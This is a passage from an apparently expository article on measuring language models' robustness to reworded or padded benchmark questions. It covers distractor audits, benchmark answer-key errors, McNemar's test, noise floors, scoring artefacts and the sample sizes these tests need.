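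Another weakness is the disagreement between auditors. Claude Opus also labelled the distractors and accepted 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.32 is low.

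It is less damaging than it looks, though. If the group calculated kappa on the decision to keep or reject, the figures imply that the two auditors agreed on about 73% of the distractors, and that Claude accepted roughly 100 of the 117 that GPT-5.5 accepted. GPT-5.5 mostly applied a stricter standard to the same scale. The falls were also indistinguishable from zero on Claude's larger selection, so the result holds with either auditor.

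The most serious objection is that the filter may have removed hard but fair questions along with the ambiguous ones. If a detail is likely to mislead one model, another model is also likely to classify it as possibly relevant, so a model used as an auditor may reject questions that would have exposed weak reasoning. The published examples give this objection some support. The audit accepted "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off", because the question was about a later period, but rejected a detail about last month's sale price. Both details are about the past, and most shoppers would easily ignore last month's price.

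The re-run also used only 117 questions. With accuracy near 95%, chance can move a score on a sample that small by about 4 points in either direction. The re-run therefore rules out a 30-point drop from clearly irrelevant details, but not a 3-point drop.

### Pattern matching or a different reading

After their paper first appeared, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an appendix replying to critics, but they addressed only a criticism of their statistics on the effect of new names and numbers. They argued that anyone who truly understands a problem and solves it should also solve every superficial variation of it. That standard is reasonable, but it applies only if the variation is superficial. Whether the GSM-NoOp variations are superficial is in dispute, and the appendix does not discuss this.

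One experiment in the GSM-NoOp paper counts against a purely conversational explanation. Instead of ordinary solved problems, the prompt contained eight solved GSM-NoOp problems, each with a statement that the solution ignored. A person who had wrongly assumed that every detail matters would soon learn otherwise from these examples. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. These are small models, and the paper does not report the same test for GPT-4o, so the result may be weak evidence about stronger ones.

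In a companion experiment, the eight examples were versions of the same problem without the added statement, and accuracy again hardly recovered. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as further evidence of a deep flaw, since the examples spelled out the reasoning the model needed. But the conversational explanation fits the result equally well. If someone asks nearly the same question eight times and then adds a detail the ninth time, it is natural to conclude that the detail matters.

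The two explanations are also closer than the dispute suggests. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training questions contained only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such questions would learn to use every number it sees. One can call this a pattern picked up from the training data or a sensible expectation about how people write arithmetic problems. Either way, good reasoning requires the model to drop the expectation when the text gives it reason to, as o1-preview should have done when the question mentioned last year's prices.

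Both groups' grading made this harder to see because it took the last number in each reply as the model's answer. A reply such as "Oliver has 190 kiwis, or 185 if you leave out the small ones" would count as wrong, although it is arguably the best reply to an ambiguous question. Reading a sample of the failed replies would show how often this happened.

It would be more informative to give the kiwi problem to adults who haven't seen it before. If most of them answer 190, then 185 is an error, whatever its cause, but if a third of them answer 185, the question is a poor test of reasoning. Neither group reports having tried this.

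For now, the large falls on GSM-NoOp are weak evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Better evidence comes from questions with only one sensible reading. One such problem asks how many 6-seat buses are needed for a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its June 2024 version, correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738, which is wrong on any reading of the question. The model had applied the usual last step of a bus problem, rounding up, to an answer that was already a whole number.

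### Errors in the original answer key

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found the bus problem while inspecting models' errors on two arithmetic benchmarks, SVAMP and GSM8K. They wanted to know whether the remaining errors on old, nearly solved benchmarks came from the models or from flawed questions. They gave samples from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table shows four of the resulting benchmarks, which they call "platinum" benchmarks.

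| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed | Answer corrected | Share of models' errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SVAMP (simpler arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

In the GSM8K sample, 9% of the questions were faulty (the paper's introduction gives 5%), and these questions accounted for about half of the models' apparent errors. These figures are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the answer key.

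One GSM8K problem mentions ten stalls and then refers to "each of the twenty stalls". Another asks how many fish two people caught and counts starfish as fish. In an SVAMP problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, but the key includes the distractor and gives 9 instead of 6. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that writers deliberately changed so that the passage no longer answers them. Some of these edits produced nonsense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", where the writer changed "is" to "isn't".

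*KisMATH* (2025) reports a lower count for GSM8K. Of 1,000 problems, 11 had wrong answers and 9 were ambiguous, or 2% in all. Both counts put wrong answers at about 1% or less, so they differ almost entirely in the number of ambiguous or badly written questions. This is partly because the lower count came from checking only problems where the answer from a single strong model, OpenAI's o3, differed from the key, while Vendrow and colleagues inspected every problem that any of several models had missed. People also differ over when a question is unclear enough to throw out.

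Faulty questions distort both a model's measured accuracy and its count of flips. If the answer key says Jake brought 9 balloons but the correct answer is 6, a model that answers 6 before and after the rewording is marked wrong both times, which lowers its accuracy but produces no flip. A model that first answers 9 and then answers 6 after a clearer rewording has improved, but the tester records a flip from right to wrong.

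Ambiguous questions distort the results more, because a small change in wording can easily switch a model from one reading to the other. Suppose 90 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and a rewording flips the model's answer on 20% of those but only 1% of the 910 clear ones. That makes 18 flips on ambiguous questions and about 9 on clear ones, so two-thirds of the flips come from less than a tenth of the questions. As with faulty paraphrases, the distortion is greatest for strong models. Testers should fix or remove faulty questions before rewording them, because every reworded version will have the same fault.

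### Writing distractors that need less checking

Adding a detail that obviously has nothing to do with the problem can avoid ambiguity, but it makes the text strange. *DIMSUM* (2025) left out an existing set of such problems for this reason, giving the example of a story about money that mentions the shoe size of a character's brother. A model that gets such a problem wrong may be reacting to odd text that no user would write.

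*DAGGER* (2026) describes a middle course, using arithmetic problems in Bangla. One type of distractor gives a number of the same kind of object that the question is about, but ties it to a different person or situation. In Mira's problem, the tester could add "Her brother Tomas buys 3 bags of rolls." The sentence fits the story and contains a tempting number, but the answer stays 19 as long as the question specifies the rolls Mira has left. "How many rolls are left?" could include her brother's.

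Such distractors mostly test whether a model keeps track of who owns what. A tester who also wants to add details about smaller kiwis, past prices or planned donations will need an audit to check that the right answer is still the same.

### An audit procedure

The following steps suit any change that might affect the answer. For typos and formatting changes, checking a sample of questions is enough. For added details and free paraphrases, the tester should check every question if the budget allows.

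1. **Write down the rule for "same answer" before running any model.** For Mira's problem, the rule might be that the answer is the number of rolls she holds at the end, whatever their condition, and that a changed question passes only if a careful adult reading it for the first time would say 19. Under this rule the burnt rolls fail, because some careful adults would say 16. Without a written rule, it is tempting to call a question fair once a model has got it wrong.

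2. **Have people solve the changed question without seeing the original.** Someone who has seen both versions knows which detail the tester added and will discount it. Solving is also a stricter test than judging whether two texts mean the same, because it forces the reader to commit to an interpretation. Three to five solvers per question would be a reasonable number, and they should show their working, so that the tester can tell a slip in arithmetic from a different reading.

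3. **Add a judge from another model family.** A model that wrote an ambiguous sentence may well read it as it was intended. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases that Romanou and colleagues used, which is a weak point in an otherwise careful check. The judge should work out the answer for itself and should not know how the tester changed the question.

4. **Report how far the judges agreed.** The report should include kappa and the share of questions that each judge accepted. As the GSM-NoOp re-run illustrates, a low kappa can mean that one judge is stricter or that the judges have different ideas of what counts as relevant, and only the second casts doubt on the rule.

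5. **Publish the rejected questions, with the models' results on them.** Readers can then see whether the audit removed ambiguous questions or merely difficult ones.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure for questions about spreadsheets in *TrustDABench*. Kimi K3 changed the tables, a simple program checked that each file had changed as intended, and GPT-5.4 worked out the answer without seeing how the item had been made. Ten experts then voted on the items, and an item stayed in only if at least 90% of its votes were in favour. The experts kept about 86% of the candidates, rejecting roughly one in seven even after two automatic checks. However, they saw the original question and the whole history of each change, so they may have missed ambiguities that a fresh reader would have noticed.

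Model judges can be too lenient, as the checker for SECA's rephrasings was, or too strict. In *FaithformBench* (2026), which tested edits meant to make a step in a mathematical argument invalid, people and a panel of language models disagreed on 9 of the checked items, and in 7 of those the panel rejected an edit that the person accepted. Leaving out every edit the panel had rejected changed no model's main score by more than 0.01, but the same calculation on the GSM-NoOp re-run changes the conclusion entirely.

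The audit should cover questions where the model's answer stayed the same as well as those where it flipped. CatAttack's human check covered only the apparent failures. If a tester removes faulty questions only from the flips, the flip rate comes out too low.

Testers can still use ambiguous questions they rejected to measure how often a model points out the ambiguity or gives both answers, which are the best replies. In a related test, Shi, Liu and colleagues altered spreadsheets by removing data needed for the answer or making it contradictory. A model got full marks for declining to answer or asking for clarification with the right reason, and half marks for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models, with an average of only 24%.

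## Telling real flips from chance

An audit can establish that the right answer stayed the same, but a flip on an audited question may still be a coincidence. Suppose a tester asks a model 500 audited questions, once in their original wording and once reworded, with these results:

| | Reworded: right | Reworded: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Original: wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
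| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

Accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, and the answers to 70 questions (14%) flipped. The tester needs one test for whether the rewording lowered accuracy and another for whether it caused any of the flips.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy

If the rewording did no harm overall, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the 70 flips would split roughly 35 to 35. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how uneven the split is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists it as the test for paired pass/fail results. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the statistic is

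(b − c)² / (b + c).

Here the test statistic is 10² / 70 = 1.43, which gives a p-value of about 0.23. This means a harmless rewording would still produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%, so the drop isn't statistically significant. The rewording may still do harm, because the 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.3.

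The p-value depends on the number of flips as well as the size of the drop. If 15 answers had gone from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 2 points, but the statistic would have been 5.0 and the p-value 0.025.

McNemar's test is a paired test, since it compares two answers to the same question. A tester who compared 80% with 78% as if they came from different sets of questions would lose precision. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error in it) would be 2.6 points instead of 1.7. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general relation:

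SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them across questions. In this case r is 0.58, because the model mostly got the same questions right in both wordings.

Pairing a model's answers by question can show that a drop in accuracy is unlikely to be chance, even when the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) put a false health claim, labelled as unsupported by evidence, in front of 300 health questions. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 66% (60.5% to 71.1%) to 58% (52.3% to 63.4%). Only about 58 of its answers changed, and it lost 24 more right answers than it gained. Even if all 58 changes were flips between right and wrong, McNemar's statistic would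 be about 9.9, with a p-value of about 0.002.

Zhao and Yang's intervals overlap for three of their four models, all except Mistral 7B, although they say the intervals do not overlap. Unlike the flip rate used here, theirs also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Measuring the noise floor

McNemar's test doesn't show whether the rewording caused the 70 flips. The rewording might have helped the model on some questions and hurt it on others, or the model's answers might have flipped just as often on repeats of the original questions.

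Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. If the tester asks it twice, the answers go from right to wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and from wrong to right with the same probability, so 18% of repeat pairs contain a flip. If the chance of a right answer is p, the chance of a flip is 2p(1 − p). If all 500 questions had a 90% chance of a right answer, asking them again with the same wording would flip 90 answers on average, more than the 70 that flipped after the rewording.

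The tester has to measure the noise floor by asking the original questions again, because it can't be worked out from accuracy alone. A model with 80% accuracy on 500 questions might always get the same 400 right and miss the other 100, in which case repeating them would produce no flips. Or it might have an 80% chance of getting each question right, and then an average of 32% of answers would flip between right and wrong when the questions were repeated.

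To measure the effect of a rewording, it is better to ask each wording several times and compare the shares of right answers than to subtract flip rates. If repetition flips 12% of answers and rewording flips 14%, subtraction gives an effect of about 2 points, which can mislead when the rewording makes a question clearer. For example, if the chance of a right answer rises from 90% to 100%, only 10% of answer pairs will flip between wordings. That is fewer than the 18% that flip when the original wording is repeated, even though the rewording had a real effect.

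Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut for removing noise, even where a model allows it. If a model gets a true/false question right 51% of the time, it will nearly always get it right at a temperature of 0. A rewording that lowers the 51% to 49% will then make it nearly always wrong, and the tester will record a complete flip for a 2-point change. In Miller's example, the chances of a right answer are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across such questions. Setting the temperature to 0 then removes the variation between repeats but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Zhao and Yang ran their models at 0, so some of their flips may come from borderline questions like these.

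### Meaningless words before a question

Zhang and colleagues built a noise floor into their experiment, which put irrelevant text before questions. They made a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words, each a random string of 3 to 8 letters, and left out strings that occur often in English. From these words they built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, and they placed one context at a time before a question as a separate message.

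The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science; Humanity's Last Exam, on specialist knowledge; and SimpleQA Verified, on short facts. The researchers used 500 questions from each, except for GPQA Diamond, from which they used 190. Eight models answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of 10 contexts, for a total of about 540,000 answers. The researchers set the temperature to 1 and turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level for models that cannot switch it off.

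For each question i, let sᵢ₀ be the model's chance of a right answer without a context and sᵢⱼ its chance with context j. With M contexts, the average change is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate two measures over all N questions. *Instability* is the average size of the change, whichever way it goes:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most. If m is a tenth of N, rounded up, then

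WTD = −(1/m) × (the sum of the m lowest values of Δᵢ).

Suppose a test has ten questions. The model's chance of a right answer falls by 50 points on one question, rises by 40 on another, rises by 10 on a third, and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy does not change, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50.

Instability and worst-tail degradation both come out above zero even when the context has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 points on average by chance. Instability ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out. Chance affects worst-tail degradation even more, because this measure selects the questions whose scores happened to drop the most.

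To estimate this noise, the researchers used a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the data already collected:

1. For each question, they took the 20 answers that the model gave without a context.
2. They drew from these at random, putting each answer back after drawing it, to make a pretend baseline and ten pretend context groups.
3. They calculated both measures as if the pretend groups were real. Any instability had to be noise, because all the answers came from the same condition.
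4. They repeated this 1,000 times, averaged the results and subtracted the averages from the real measurements.

The correction for noise was large. On GPQA, GPT-5.5 appeared to lose 28.9 points on its worst tenth of questions, but the noise floor was 16.8, which left a loss of about 12. Mistral Large 3 had a raw loss of 65.3 points and a noise floor of 12.1, which left 53.2. The next table gives each model's highest figure on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points. The last two columns are net of noise.

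| Model | Largest change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 both had stable accuracy, but GPT-4.1 lost nearly twice as much on the worst-affected questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from uninformative text, so a highly unstable model does not necessarily get worse overall.

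Subtracting the noise floor may remove slightly too much, because when some questions really do get worse, luck has less influence on which ones land in the worst tenth than it does in the pretend experiments. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using half of the answers to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure its loss. This gave higher losses than subtracting the noise floor in 31 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, including 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 on GPQA and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3. These figures are imprecise because a tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 6.9 to 24.4 points.

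The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. On MMLU-Pro, the 50 questions where one model's performance fell most typically included about 8 of the 50 where another's fell most, compared with about 5 by chance. Noise could hide a real correlation, so the researchers checked how well each model's changes matched between two halves of its own answers. They matched well enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models on MMLU-Pro would have shown up as at least 0.22. A tester therefore can't list the fragile questions for one model and expect the list to apply to others.

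Ambiguity did not explain the changes either. Three language models flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or incomplete, and the flags had no relation to how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. Accuracy tended to change more on questions where the model was uncertain, getting them sometimes right and sometimes wrong, though not in a predictable direction. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.21 when each was calculated from separate answers. Using the same answers for both had inflated it to 0.66, because the same chance variation affected both.

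Contexts of only ten tokens also caused some instability, as did ordinary text such as random webpages and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark. More reasoning reduced the instability without eliminating it.

### New names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

Chance is also at issue in the main result of GSM-Symbolic, for which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in 100 school arithmetic problems. The new numbers changed the right answers but not the method of solution. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers suggested that the models had seen the originals in training.

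GSM-Symbolic did not test whether the falls in accuracy it reported were statistically significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) did so in a blog post, using the published scores. Each problem had 50 new versions but only one original, so every comparison relied on a baseline of 100 answers. A model that gets 80 of 100 originals right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. Testing each model separately, they found that 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and 1 did significantly better. When they tested seven largely unrelated models together, they found some evidence of a general decline. The much larger falls on GSM-NoOp, the version with an added irrelevant statement, were significant for every model, so the dispute there is about what the falls mean.

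Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so they had to assume that all the problems were equally hard and that a model's answers to versions of the same problem were independent. Both assumptions are false, and the second can badly distort a test. A problem that is hard for a model tends to be hard in all 50 versions, so 5,000 answers to 100 problems contain much less information than answers to 5,000 different problems.

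MGSM has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the correct standard error on it was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 versions as independent questions. The same problem affects any test with several paraphrases per question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

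Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the original 25 models again, all with openly available weights, and analysed the answers problem by problem. They used a mixed model, a statistical formula that separates the effect of the new wording from the difficulty of each problem:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · V + uᵢ.

Here p is the chance that the language model gets the question right, and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The term uᵢ, called a random effect, describes how easy problem i is for that language model across all versions of the problem. The formula assumes that these values follow a bell curve. The coefficient b is the effect of being a new version. If a new version halves the odds, for instance, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, and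 the chance of a right answer falls from 80% to 67%.

To see how far b might be due to chance, the researchers drew 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant effect, and all 8 effects were declines.

Even 8 may be too many, since 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average when there are no real effects. Długosz and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Only phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, passed.

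The re-run also casts doubt on two of the four differences that Ivanova and colleagues found. In the original results, as Długosz and colleagues reprint them, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B each have exactly the same score on the new versions as their own instruction-tuned variants, which looks like a copying error. In the re-run, Gemma 7B's reported fall of 24.4 points shrank to 0.3, and Llama 3 8B's reported gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6.

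The results don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions and any quirk of those questions would affect them all. Still, it suggests that the study had too few original questions to judge each model separately, rather than that there was no effect.

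A general decline would still not prove that the models had memorised the originals, because the new problems contained larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the one template the paper printed. The original problem had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template drew totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting the sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is most of the 5.9 points the model lost in the study. For the instruction-following Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

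Using the full set of questions, Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new versions were larger overall. They extended their formula with a term for the combined length of the numbers in each question, measured as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For Mira's 6, 4 and 5 the sum is 2.1, and for 60, 40 and 50 it would be 5.1. With this term, the effect of the new versions stayed significant in only 4 of the 8 models.

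Phi-2 was one of those 4, but another experiment suggests that arithmetic was its problem too. When prompted to write a short program and leave the calculation to the computer, it scored 63% on the originals and 67% on the new versions. A model that could only repeat memorised solutions should also have failed to write the right program.

All 20 models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a test for memorisation should use new numbers about as large as the old ones.

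### Flips that come from the scoring

Some flips occur because the scoring program misreads a reply. Suppose a model answers Mira's original question with "Mira has 19 rolls left" and the reworded one with "Mira has 19 left after giving away 5". A program that takes the last number in each reply will read the second answer as 5 and record a flip. Repeating the original question may not expose the error, because the new wording may have led the model to phrase its reply differently.

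Bad scoring can also hide flips. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had to pick the value of 22 / 2 + 9 from ten options. Without pseudo-words, it began with "A. 19", then calculated 20 and switched to option H. When pseudo-words were added, it stayed at 19. Their grader scored the model's final answer, so it recorded a change. A program that took the first letter would have marked both replies wrong.

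In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much scoring contributes to the instability reported in earlier studies. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the labels of the answer options but not the questions. They scored the replies with traditional methods where these existed, and again with a language model judge, which received the question, the right answer and the reply.

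For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, without using a full reply. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counts the words a reply shares with the answer key, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the key has "50 years".

On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under traditional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the 12 scores spread, was 28 points under traditional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Model rankings were also steadier with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means two templates put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Each row compares the same models under both methods, with all seven models for MATH and four for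 each of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A judge isn't always necessary. In the MATH row, the traditional program gave rankings as stable as the judge's, and it works by simplifying expressions and checking whether two formulas are equivalent. On GPQA, even with the better scoring, the order of the models still depended heavily on the template. That row covers only four models of similar size, so small differences in accuracy could easily reorder them.

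Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. Three students graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. The correctness of the answer changed at least once across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those from GPQA. Hua and colleagues treat this as minimal variation, but a user who picks one of the failing wordings still gets a wrong answer.

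The finding matters most for older studies. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Its scores had a standard deviation of 14 points across templates under traditional scoring but only 1.8 with the judge, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Much of the large variation reported in older studies, such as the 76-point swing that Sclar and colleagues found for formatting changes, may therefore come from the scoring method. Nobody can tell how much without rescoring the original replies. Until someone does, these figures are poor evidence that models used to be far more fragile than they are now.

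A tester who has saved the full replies can read all 70 flips from the 500-question test in less than an hour. Some replies that did not flip are also worth reading, as the sum with 22 and 9 illustrates. Judges make mistakes too, so the tester should compare a sample of their marks with a person's. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with the students overall, but less closely on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more with each other.

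### How many questions and repeats a test needs

The 500-question test at the start of this section was too small for its purpose. If the rewording had truly lowered accuracy by 2 points, a test of that size with a 14% flip rate would have detected the drop only about 22% of the time. By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions it needs is then roughly

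n = 7.85 × (flip rate) / (drop)²,

where 7.85 comes from those two percentages. For a drop of 2 points (0.02), this gives:

| Flip rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 785 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 14% | 2,750 |
| 20% | 3,930 |

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so detecting a 1-point drop takes four times as many questions as detecting a 2-point drop. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that even with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between models is often indistinguishable from chance.

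Many benchmarks have fewer than 2,750 questions, but the tester can ask each one several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of noise. Repeats reduce prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Only more questions reduce data noise, which arises because the test contains just some of the questions it could have contained.

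For a wording test, the noise floor measures the prediction noise, and the flipping above the noise floor roughly measures the data noise. If f is the noise floor, e is the extra flipping and K is the number of times the tester asks each wording, then

n = 7.85 × (e + f/K) / (drop)².

This assumes the reworded questions are about as noisy as the originals. Suppose 12 of the 14 points in the flip rate are noise. The table shows what it takes to detect a 2-point drop.

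| Times each wording is asked | Questions needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,750 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 4 | 980 | 7,850 |
| 10 | 630 | 12,600 |
| 20 | 510 | 20,400 |

New questions are the better choice when the tester has them, because each one adds more information than a repeat. Repeats are useful when questions are scarce or expensive to audit. Instead of asking one reworded version ten times, the tester can ask ten different rewordings once each, which makes the result depend less on one choice of words. The calculation should still use one average per question rather than count the ten answers as ten questions.

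Showing that a new wording lowered a model's accuracy on a particular question takes far more repeats. To detect a fall from a 90% to a 70% chance of a right answer, the tester needs about 60 answers to each wording, and more to avoid false alarms when checking hundreds of questions. The 20 answers per condition that Zhang and colleagues collected are enough to estimate how unstable a model is overall, but not to identify every unstable question.

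Repeats also can't make up for a very small benchmark. With 2 points of extra flipping, detecting a 2-point drop requires at least 390 questions, however many times each is asked, so the 190 from GPQA would not be enough. This limit applies to claims about questions in general. A company that cares only about 190 fixed questions, such as the ones on its own help page, has no data noise and can get as precise an answer as its budget allows by repeating them.

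## Comparing models fairly

Which of two models is more robust to rewording can depend on the measure. Suppose a tester rewords 100 questions, and model A's accuracy falls from 98% to 94% while model B's falls from 80% to 76%. The models tie on accuracy lost, at 4 points each. B does better on the relative increase in errors, because its errors rise by a fifth, from 20 to 24, while A's triple, from 2 to 6. Suppose also that A lost 4 right answers and gained none, while B lost 10 and gained 6. Then A does better on the share of right answers that became wrong, which is about 4% for A (4 of 98) and 12.5% for B (10 of 80).

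| Measure | Model A | Model B | Harder hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point drop | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Error ratio (errors after / errors before) | 3.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.14 | 0.23 | A |
| Right answers that became wrong | 4.1% (4 of 98) | 12.5% (10 of 80) | B |

The point drop is a useful measure for a company that pays for every wrong answer. If its customers ask 10,000 questions a month, rewording them causes 400 extra errors with either model. The company should still buy A, which gets 94% of the reworded questions right. Every measure in the table describes how much accuracy a model loses, but a buyer usually cares more about how accurate the model is after the rewording.

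The error ratio is useful for nearly perfect models, where people rely on errors being rare. If staff check every error by hand, tripling the errors triples their work. But the ratio is unreliable when a model makes few errors on the original questions. If A had missed one original question instead of two, its 6 errors on the reworded questions would give a ratio of 6 instead of 3.

Log-odds are useful for comparing sensitivity between models with different starting accuracies. A's odds of answering correctly fell from 49:1 to about 16:1. If the rewording had cut B's odds by the same factor, B's accuracy would have dropped from 80% to 56%. This comparison assumes that a change in wording multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level of ability, which may be false. Log-odds also can't be used at 100% accuracy, where the odds are infinite, and they are misleading on multiple-choice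 tests when a model already scores close to chance.

The flip rate among questions first answered correctly is the right measure for someone who has seen a model answer a question correctly and wants to know whether it will still do so when the question is reworded. Its weakness is that some correct first answers are lucky. A model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right, and if it guesses again on those, it will get three-quarters of them wrong, whatever the wording. Weaker models guess more often, so they need a noise floor even more than strong models do.

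A tester should choose the measure before seeing the results and publish all four counts for each model: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, and wrong then right. Readers can then calculate any of the measures themselves.

### Questions chosen because one model fails them

The choice of questions can also determine which model looks more robust. Suppose two equally robust models each fail 10% of 1,000 reworded questions, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 questions that the first model failed, that model scores 0% on them and the second scores about 90%. Keeping only the second model's failures would reverse the result. Asking the questions again removes only the failures that were due to chance, so the model used to select the questions would still look worse.

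Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, made an early and careful study of this bias. They worked with 18 language models of the time, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and four sets of questions. Two sets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two test common sense. The researchers selected hard questions with a procedure called AFLite:

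1. They partly trained one model, the adversary, on the task and used it to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training questions.
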